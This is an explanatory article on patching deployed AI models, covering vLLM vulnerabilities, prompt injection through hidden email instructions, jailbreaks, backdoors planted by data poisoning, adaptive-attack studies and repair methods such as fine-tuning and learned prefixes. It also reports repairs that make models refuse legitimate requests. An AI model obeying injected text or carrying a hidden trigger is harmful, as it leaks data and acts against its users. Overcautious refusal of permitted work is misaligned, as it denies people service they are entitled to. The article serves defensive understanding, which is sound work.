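# Security patching of deployed AI models and contingency plans for when updates cannot be delivered

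## What a deployed AI system consists of and what patching means

Security patching means changing software already in use to remove or reduce a known security flaw, which an attacker could exploit to cause harm. With ordinary programs, the maker routinely writes a corrected version and the user installs it. This process only partly suits AI models. Their flaws may lie in numbers the model learned in training, which a programmer cannot correct by finding and rewriting a faulty line. A repair may stop some attacks but not others, and copies of the model may run on machines the maker cannot reach. Anyone who depends on such a model therefore also needs a contingency plan, a set of measures decided in advance for when a flaw is known but nobody can deliver an adequate update in time.

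ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, distinguishes between developers, system operators and end-users. A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system, including by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). A system operator, or deployer, sets up or maintains the system in its own infrastructure. An end-user is a person who uses the deployed system. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

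A company might use an email assistant, built on a language model, that reads incoming mail, looks up customer records and can send replies. An attacker could send the company an email with a hidden line, perhaps in white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to forward customer records to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the records leak without anyone breaking into a server.

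### The layers of the system

The innermost layer is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. A language model uses them to repeatedly compute which fragment of text is likely to come next. The weights are stored in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy or replace, but these files contain no passage about customer records, for example, that someone could find and correct.

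A serving program, such as the open-source package vLLM, loads the weights into memory, receives requests and returns the model's output. It is conventional code that depends on other conventional code, including libraries that decode images, and any of this code can have bugs.

The system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that the application's designer places before everything else the model reads. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of one that casts the model as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The email assistant's prompt might tell the model to summarise each message, draft a reply and never send customer data outside the company. A designer can rewrite the prompt in minutes, but it is only text in the model's input, and other text in that input can counteract it.

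Input and output filters are separate programs, some of them small models, that inspect the text entering and leaving the model. Microsoft places one such safety system in the platform that runs the model and another in the application. The second also inspects traffic to and from plugins and data connections.

The outermost layer is the data the system can fetch and the tools it can operate. For the assistant, these are the mailboxes, the customer database and the function that sends mail. Software around the model carries out the action specified in the model's output and feeds the result back as new input. A system that works in this loop is called an agent. This layer largely determines how much harm a flaw can do. For example, an assistant that can draft replies but not send them cannot forward a customer list on its own, whatever text it receives.

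The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of convention. Microsoft describes three layers, while *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes five. Both also include the people and business rules around the system. For patching, it is more useful to divide the system by how each part is changed. Weights must be retrained or replaced, and serving software needs a code update. A system prompt only needs to be edited, and an administrator can simply withdraw a tool permission.

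### An ordinary patch from report to installation

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a security or functionality problem or adds a capability. In security work, a patch usually means only a change distributed to remove or reduce a known flaw.

The process starts with a report. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, credits Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team with finding a bug in vLLM. The server unpacked incoming data unsafely, so anyone with access to its interface could crash it and perhaps run commands on it. They used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and normally holds back the details until a fix is ready. The maintainers then corrected the code, and the database entry lists versions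 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 as affected and 0.11.1 as the first fixed version. Such a public notice is called an advisory, and an operator can use it to check by version number whether its installation has the flaw.

Another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, shows how specific an advisory can be. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it is. According to NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, a vLLM server that received an invalid image returned an error message containing one of those addresses, which cut the attacker's search from 4 billion guesses to about eight. A separate bug in an image decoder then allowed the attacker to overwrite memory and run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that the attacker sends a link to a malicious video to a server that runs a video model, and that a default installation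 requires no password. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

The work then passes to the system operator. In Souppaya and Scarfone's cycle, the operator first determines whether the flaw affects its systems, which requires an inventory of installed software down to individual packages. It then chooses a response. It can accept the risk, move to a hosted service whose vendor does the patching, or uninstall the software. It can also isolate the vulnerable machine, which is a compensating control, meaning a safeguard around a flaw that remains unrepaired. Only a patch or a newer version eliminates the flaw and keeps all the software's functions.

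To patch a system, an operator obtains the file, checks that it is authentic and unaltered, tests it, installs it and restarts the program if necessary. The operator then verifies that the new version is running and continues to check, because someone may later restore an old backup that contains the flaw. Testing takes time, during which attackers can exploit the flaw, but skipping it risks a regression, in which something that worked before the update fails after it. The operator can then roll back to the earlier version, but this also restores the flaw.

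There is often another supplier between the maker and the operator. Red Hat, for example, builds vLLM into several of its AI products and rated the vLLM vulnerability CVE-2026-22778 critical. NVD received the vulnerability's entry on 2 February 2026, and Red Hat was still adding update notices to that entry on 29 June. Red Hat offered no workaround that met its criteria for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. Some operators may therefore have waited months for a fix that was already public.

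### Two flaws in the email assistant

Suppose the assistant runs on vLLM 0.14.0 with a model that can process video attachments. An attacker could use CVE-2026-22778 to take over the server and read customer records from there. (This attack would not work with a text-only model.) The ordinary patching routine fixes the leak completely. The operator installs version 0.14.1, restarts the server and confirms the version number. The weights, system prompt, filters and tools stay the same, and so do the assistant's replies.

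The hidden line in the attacker's message, by contrast, is a prompt injection, an instruction buried in material the model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and computes the next fragment from all of it. NIST traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to this missing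 separation.

So the maintainers have no faulty line of code to correct, and no version number separates vulnerable releases from fixed ones. A developer can train the model to prioritize its real instructions over text in an email that looks like an instruction, and an operator can block the wording of a known attack. But an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever close prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, so a fix may be only partial.

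The flaw also involves more than one part of the system. CoSAI examines a similar case, in which a customer chatbot leaks personal data from a connected database. It finds something to correct in the model's susceptibility, the application's input checks, the platform's isolation of one customer from another, and the deploying organisation's choice of which data the chatbot could reach.

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. NIST uses "jailbreak" only for attacks by the system's own user, such as an employee who gets the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice. In the hidden-line example, the attacker is a stranger who sent an email, not the employee using the assistant.

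A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an assistant might handle email correctly for years and forward records only when the subject line contains a particular phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping material into the developer's training data. Poisoning can also make the model worse at its job without any trigger. In both cases the damage is in the weights, so updating the serving software does not remove it.

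### The same assistant in three forms

Who can repair the assistant depends on where it runs. In the hosted form, the company subscribes to a finished product and the model runs on the provider's servers. CoSAI lists email assistants among the typical uses of such managed applications. The provider is the developer and maintains the service. The company is a system operator only in that it connects the assistant to its own mail and records. When the provider changes the weights, customers get the change without installing anything.

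In the self-hosted form, the company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it with vLLM on its own servers. The company can change every layer, and it becomes a developer itself once it fine-tunes the weights. The original developer can publish a better version but cannot install it for the company, and may not know that this copy exists.

In the old offline form, a supplier installed the system some years ago on a machine without internet access. A relay carries only email in and out of the closed network, so the hidden line can still arrive by email and customer records can still be sent out. Updates come on removable media, if at all, and the hardware may be too weak to run a newer model.

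Control over the layers falls out roughly as follows, on CoSAI's division of tasks for the hosted and self-hosted forms:

| Layer | Hosted by the provider | Self-hosted on open weights | Old offline system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Company, by fine-tuning or by switching to another model | Supplier's technician on site, if the hardware can run the replacement |
| Serving software | Provider | Company | Technician, from removable media |
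| System prompt | Provider; the company may adjust some settings | Company | Company, if the supplier left the text open to editing |
| Input and output filters | Provider | Company | Technician on the machine; company at the mail relay |
| Tools and data | Provider builds the connections; company decides which mailboxes and records they reach | Company | Company, through permissions on the mail server and database |

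Tools and data are the only layer over which the company has some control in every form of deployment. Even if it cannot change the model, it can cut the assistant off from the customer database or revoke its permission to send mail. With other layers, the company may have the right to make changes but not the ability. For example, a company that self-hosts is free to retrain the weights but may employ nobody who knows how. In an intermediate arrangement, a company can rent access to a provider's model and write the system prompt and the connections itself. The provider then keeps the weights and the serving software, and the company looks after most of the rest.

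### When no update arrives

A late patch is not the same as an undeliverable one. Operators wait for a maintenance window, or finish their tests, and then the update goes in. In four situations it does not:

- No adequate fix exists, because nobody has found a change that closes the flaw well enough, as with the hidden line in the email.
- The developer cannot reach the copy, because it runs on a machine that somebody else controls, such as the company's self-hosted server.
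- The installation cannot accept the change, for example because the offline machine lacks the memory for it or would need a new certification afterwards.
- Nobody maintains the model any longer, so nobody will write the fix even if it would be easy.

Souppaya and Scarfone list close counterparts of three of these situations for ordinary software: a patch that is not ready yet, a product past the end of its support, and equipment that needs extensive testing and certification before anyone may update it. They do not list a copy beyond the developer's reach, presumably because they write for the organisation that holds the copy and can install the patch itself. Several situations can also occur together. For example, the offline assistant's supplier may have gone out of business, and the machine may also be unable to load a newer model.

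## When a flaw in a model counts as fixed

An operator who has installed vLLM 0.14.1 can test the fix by sending the server an invalid image and checking that the error message no longer contains a memory address. If the test passes, the fix should also hold for other invalid images, because the same corrected code handles them. A reviewer can read that code to confirm this.

A flaw in a model is a tendency to misbehave over a vast set of inputs, and usually nobody can identify the weights that cause it. The hidden line in the email could be in any language and any wording. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. Serving software also usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the assistant may ignore a malicious email on Monday and obey an identical one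 on Tuesday. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a proposal for reporting such flaws, therefore notes that an issue in a machine-learning model, unlike an ordinary software bug, has to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A claim to have fixed the issue needs the same kind of evidence.

### A rate, an adaptive attacker and a check for damage

A model flaw counts as fixed when a change brings the attack success rate down to a stated level without causing unacceptable regressions. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim, and it must be measured against attackers who adapt to the change.

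A stated attack success rate means little without the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures that the developer Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. A company can accept a higher rate in an assistant that only drafts replies than in one that can send out the customer database.

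The condition about regressions is needed because a developer can reach a rate of zero by making the assistant refuse all mail. Milder versions happen in practice. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than the previous version, but also refused more legitimate ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of several defences by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. One defence, a filter called PromptGuard, discards any document it flags, including the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent behind this filter finished only 16.19% of its users' real tasks. A tester would have to measure how much ordinary mail the email assistant handles correctly before and after the change, both with and without an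 attack in the mailbox.

### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose a test finds that 1% of attempts succeed. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them all fail with probability 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt, and 200 emails cost almost nothing to send. To keep the total risk over 200 attempts at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 60,000 test attempts without a single success.

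Assuming that attempts are independent can be misleading. If attempts against Opus 4.6 were independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would break through 95% of the time within 15 tries and practically always within 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, probably because the 17.8% average mixes situations in which the attack works easily with others in which it hardly ever works, however often the attacker repeats it.

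The assumption can also make a system look safer than it is. A real attacker learns from failures, so the 50th attempt may be much better than the first. An average of 1% could also mean that one wording in a hundred works every time, and whoever finds it can use it against every company that runs the same model. However, the operator can respond before an attacker makes 200 attempts. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, and recommends logging enough to notice the failed tool calls that result. The 87% is best read as a warning about how quickly a small rate adds up, not as a forecast for a particular company.

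### Why prompt injection leaves a remainder

Because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, no known change reduces the success rate of prompt injection to zero in a model that has to read untrusted text. David C sees training, markers around the data and detectors as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority a request carries, but a language model's input contains no reliable label of authority to check.

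The assistant also cannot ignore every request in an email, since acting on requests is much of its job. A customer may write that she has moved and would like the next invoice sent to her new address. The hidden line about customer records has the same grammatical form. The two requests differ in whether the sender is entitled to make them, which the assistant cannot determine from the text alone.

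The large developers have come to much the same view. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its browser agent, and one attack it found closely resembles the hidden line. The attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* concedes that system prompts alone cannot solve the problem and that no detector catches every attempt. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses its agent can open or pass information to.

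Rates have nevertheless fallen substantially. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both results are much better than the figures for Opus 4.6, although the tests differ. But zero successes in 129 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try. And if attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts would grow to about 24% within 200. Attacks that arrive in outside content, such as an email, also remain harder to stop than those placed directly in a prompt. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness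 against the former and 99.99% against the latter.

Some of these rates may be low enough for a particular use. For other cases, David C writes in the UK's advice that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

### How defences fare when the attacker adapts

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests measure a defence's strength. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried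 it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. They verified the successful attacks by hand because automated graders make mistakes and attackers can fool them.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The results below cover several different types.

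| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to give it priority | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens input with a separate detection model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

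Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that relied on those figures would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. On a subset of scenarios attacked by both the automated search and human competitors, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

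The attackers in this study had advantages that a stranger emailing the company would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors their program received the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues defend this by citing the usual security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design. That standard is sensible for a developer who wants to call a flaw fixed, but the percentages probably overstate the risk from a casual attacker. The researchers still find detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They caution against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed between defences. Surviving such a test does not prove that a defence is secure, since the next attacker may try something else.

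Later work still finds gaps, but smaller ones. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that searches for attacks using different techniques and retrains the agent on them. Help Net Security reports that standard attacks then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks worked on them before the retraining. One retrained model also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. This is close to the evidence needed to meet the definition of a fix, though 40 tasks is a small sample.

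The same researchers found that the number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of its coverage. They compared two automated attack tools on one small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the model retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. Its worst result was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the model retrained on the smaller one. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Both tools had checks to force variety, but one could pass its check by changing capital letters. So when a vendor reports that its assistant withstood thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

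The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears with jailbreaks of more capable models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost always failed, but a search that revised its approach as it went got Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

### A narrow jailbreak, an unknown trigger and a shared weakness

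The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about what the flaw is, as they may with a jailbreak that works on only one narrow task. In June 2026, during a dispute over such a jailbreak of its model Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This looks like a fix with a known drawback if the flaw is that one technique, but it is a small improvement if the flaw is that users can get past the safeguards at all. The 99% figure does not cover attackers who change the technique once it stops working, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. An announcement of a fix is therefore useful only if it specifies which attacks the fix covers.

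Measuring an attack's success rate cannot show whether a backdoor with an unknown trigger has been fixed. If the trigger is a three-word phrase in an email's subject line, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion candidates. A tester who does not know the phrase will almost certainly measure a success rate of zero, both before and after an attempted repair, while the person who planted the backdoor succeeds nearly every time. The operator therefore needs grounds for trusting the weights themselves, such as a record of where they and their training data came from. If someone has tampered with a published file, replacing it with a copy from before the tampering is better evidence of a fix than any number of clean tests.

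Competing models also share some weaknesses. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a notice from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws. It lists eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on which almost identical wording bypassed the safeguards. Each developer can make these jailbreaks succeed less often on its own service, and several changed theirs. But one developer's fix may do little for the public, because someone who wants forbidden instructions can move to a service that has not been fixed. In a prompt injection attack on a company's records, the attacker has to get past the assistant that company uses, so improving its model protects the company even if every rival product stays vulnerable.

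### Identifiers and severity scores

Operators track ordinary flaws by their CVE identifiers, such as CVE-2026-22778 for the bug in vLLM. The CVE Program, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, assigns these numbers so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. A CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but not whether to deal with it first, as a speaker at a CVE Program forum (2026) pointed out. To set priorities, organisations use severity scores, most commonly the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

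NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to model flaws. A CVE is meant to track a discrete weakness that someone can fix. Language models as a class are susceptible to jailbreaks, so an entry for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA would assign the identifier to the application that gives the model too much access or fails to check its input. OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy, and it generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), the program's AI working group similarly found that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models.

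The security vendor Zafran contends that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers, and Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. Without a shared identifier, two researchers may report the same weakness under different names, and an operator has no simple way to ask a supplier whether the weakness has been dealt with.

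Prompt injection already receives CVEs when it exploits a particular product. EchoLeak, an attack that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user, received CVE-2025-32711. An entry reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE describes a flaw in a set of Amazon agent tools that let a crafted prompt bypass the step at which a person approves an action, and so run code on the agent's computer. Operators could fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5, because the approval step is ordinary software.

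That suggests an identifier is worth having if it leads operators to something they can replace or change. This usually rules out a narrow jailbreak of a hosted model but includes a backdoor in a particular file of weights. NVIDIA accepts such a backdoor as the one possible exception, because operators can check whether they hold the compromised file. To check, they need to know that someone tampered with the file, but not what triggers the backdoor. For a weakness shared across models, a common name is more useful than a separate CVE for each model, and CERT/CC gave its two jailbreaks a single notice number. The objection is weakest for open-weight models. When a developer publishes weights that resist a known attack much better than the old ones, operators need to be notified to switch, and an identifier with the attack's measured success rates would serve as that notice.

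Severity is a separate question, on which the proposals disagree. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up four ratings: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 and the assessment stops. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

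0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10 that scores a jailbreak higher the more vendors and models it affects. The share of vendors affected contributes up to 2.5 points and the share of models up to 1.5, with the rest depending on how many subjects the technique works on and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every competing model therefore gets 4 points for its spread alone. On Anthropic's scale, wide spread can lower the score, because an attacker who can get equal help elsewhere gains less from the model being scored. Anthropic's approach suits a developer or government deciding how much danger one model adds, while 0DIN's is more useful for judging how widespread a problem is, which matters to a company that hopes to avoid it by changing supplier.

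Neither scale measures the damage a hidden line could do to one company's customer records, which depends on the permissions the company has given its assistant. A published score can still help an operator decide when to stop waiting for a repair. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch.

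## Repairing the model itself

A developer can change the model in several ways to stop the email assistant from obeying the hidden line. These range from replacing every weight to changing almost none, and the choice affects the cost, the access needed and what else is likely to break.

### From full retraining to single edits

The most thorough repair is retraining, in which the developer corrects the training data and trains a new model from scratch. If the flaw came from particular documents, removing them before retraining leaves no trace of them in the new model's weights. But the developer must pay the full cost of training again. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) states that guarantees based on exact retraining are usually infeasible for large language models. Retraining also does little about prompt injection, because a model trained on clean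 text still processes instructions and email as one stream.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects emails with hidden instructions and pairs each with the reply a sound assistant would give. For each email, a program runs the model and calculates the probability it gives each token (fragment of text) of the desired reply. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would increase those probabilities, and moves every weight a small step accordingly. In preference training, each email comes with a better and a worse reply, and the program adjusts the weights to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Because the developer doesn't choose which weights carry the new behaviour, they can't tell in advance which old behaviours will also change.

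Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a compressed correction. A typical weight matrix W in Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA learns a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A developer can send them as a separate file, called an adapter, or permanently add BA to the original weights.

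Direct editing replaces most of the gradual training with a calculation. MEMIT, a common method, calculates a change to a few of the model's matrices that makes it give a new answer to a chosen question while disturbing other answers as little as possible. Researchers designed such methods to update facts, such as who a company's chief executive is. *Patcher* (2026) finds that this often makes them too narrow to fix a broad weakness in safety training. Obeying instructions in email is one such weakness, because there is no single wrong answer to replace.

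Activation steering changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that are associated with refusing a request, and adding such a pattern makes the model more likely to refuse.

Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has learned. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on old mail, the model may have memorised customers' addresses. The developer uses a "forget set" of the unwanted material to train the model to stop producing those addresses, and usually also trains it on a "retain set" to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

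| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Original training data and a large computing cluster | The full cost of making the model again |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and example replies | Several times the memory needed to run the model, and a new full-size file for every copy |
| LoRA | Weights and example replies | Less memory than full fine-tuning, and a much smaller file |
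| Direct editing | Weights and a list of corrections | Little computing per correction, but side effects build up |
| Activation steering | The inside of the running model | A small extra calculation on every request |
| Unlearning | Weights, a forget set and usually a retain set | Far less than retraining, plus tests of whether the material is really gone |

A company that subscribes to a hosted assistant has none of this access unless the provider offers fine-tuning. A company that self-hosts an open-weight model can use every method except retraining, which requires the original data.

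### A learned prefix as a patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025), by Arif, Murugesan and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, proposes something closer to an ordinary patch: a small file that a vendor sends to customers between major releases. A language model first turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The patch adds 50 vectors in front of those for the user's text. These added vectors don't have to match any words. They start as the vectors of a short instruction to be safe, and training adjusts only them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The patch therefore holds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion.

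To train the prefix, the vendor needs a second model that already behaves better, the reference model. The ideal prefix P* would be

P* = arg min_P E_x [ KL( π_ref(· | x) ‖ π(· | [P; x]) ) ].

Here π_ref(· | x) is the reference model's probability distribution over the next token after a prompt x, and π(· | [P; x]) is the deployed model's distribution when the prefix P comes before x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the deployed model gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. E_x is the average over the training prompts. The best prefix brings the deployed model's predictions closest to those of the safer reference model.

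Vendors often cannot compute this, because a hosted reference model may return text without its probabilities. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate it in two stages that need only text. In the supervised stage, the prefix learns to make the deployed model reproduce the reference model's replies. In the preference stage, each prompt comes with a reply from each model, and training raises the probability of the reference model's reply relative to the deployed model's. To reduce toxic language, they kept only pairs in which the replies' toxicity scores, assigned by an automated grader on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.3 and the less toxic reply scored 0.5 or below. Both stages were necessary. After supervised training alone, the patched model preferred the safer reply only about half the time, no better than chance. Preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the text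 much less fluent.

On Llama-2-7B, the prefix did nearly as well as LoRA adapters trained on the same data:

| Patch | Numbers trained | Training time | Toxicity reduction | Added inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 69% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 69% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 73% | 24% |

The difference in the computing needed to produce each reply matters less than it seems, because an operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the model's weights, after which it requires no extra computing. The prefix still has an advantage in size. Its file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model, so it downloads in under a second on a connection where the model takes 19 minutes.

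Training the prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 96 for the detoxified reference model. A patch could therefore plausibly be ready within hours of a report, but only if a suitable reference model already exists. The reference model can come from a different family. The patched Llama-2 produced toxic text on 8% of prompts when the reference was the multilingual model Aya-23, compared with 18% when it was a safer Llama-2.

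Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes to make three compliant models refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from about 70% to zero, and three kinds of jailbreak that had worked every time stopped working. This evidence is limited because the attack that rewrote its own prompts had a budget of only five queries, far fewer than a determined adaptive attacker would use. The patched and reference models' replies also had the same perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, to four decimal places, which suggests that both gave much the same stock refusals. The researchers checked general knowledge only for the toxicity prefix, so the refusal prefix may also make models refuse harmless requests. The toxicity prefix lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B, 0.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.4 points for Aya-23.

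A vendor will eventually have to patch a second flaw. Arif and colleagues tested this case on Llama-2-7B, with one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The toxic rate below is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 replies was toxic.

| Patches in use | How the researchers combined them | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Toxicity prefix alone | – | 43% |
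| Averaged | They took the average of the two prefixes, number by number | 100% |
| Stacked | They froze the toxicity prefix, trained a second one on the patched model and used both | 83% |
| Sequential with replay | They trained one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, mixing in toxicity examples again | 58% |

Averaging eliminated the first patch's effect entirely. The toxic rate was 58% with or without replaying old examples, but replay kept the text more fluent and reduced bias further. Adding a third task, refusing harmful requests, raised the toxic rate to 85% with sequential training and 93% with stacking. The average of all three prefixes refused harmful requests slightly less often than the unpatched model did.

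The paper's conclusion states that simple concatenation combines specialist patches into one that covers several risks, but the closest test the researchers ran doesn't support this. In that test, called stacking, they placed one prefix after another and lost most of the first patch's benefit, even though the second prefix had been trained with the first in place. They report no test of joining two separately trained prefixes, and there is little reason to expect that to work better. On this evidence, a vendor fixing a new flaw has to train on all the earlier ones again and repeat all the earlier tests.

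The models in these experiments have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind current commercial assistants. None of the tests involved prompt injection. Whoever runs the model can also remove the prefix, so a company can easily roll back the patch, but the patch offers no protection against someone who downloaded the model to misuse it.

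### What a repair breaks

The toxicity prefix became less effective because training it for a second purpose overwrote what it had learned for the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect any method that keeps adjusting the same parameters. Regressions also occur when a repair changes more behavior than intended, as when a model trained to ignore instructions in email also ignores a customer's request for an invoice.

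Standard tests often miss this second kind of damage. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) collects 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models gave real help with a harmful request. Each case comes with 19 variants that have the same harmful purpose, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that share the original's structure or alarming words. The researchers used four activation-steering methods to repair four of the models. A good repair would make a model refuse the variants and still answer the harmless prompts.

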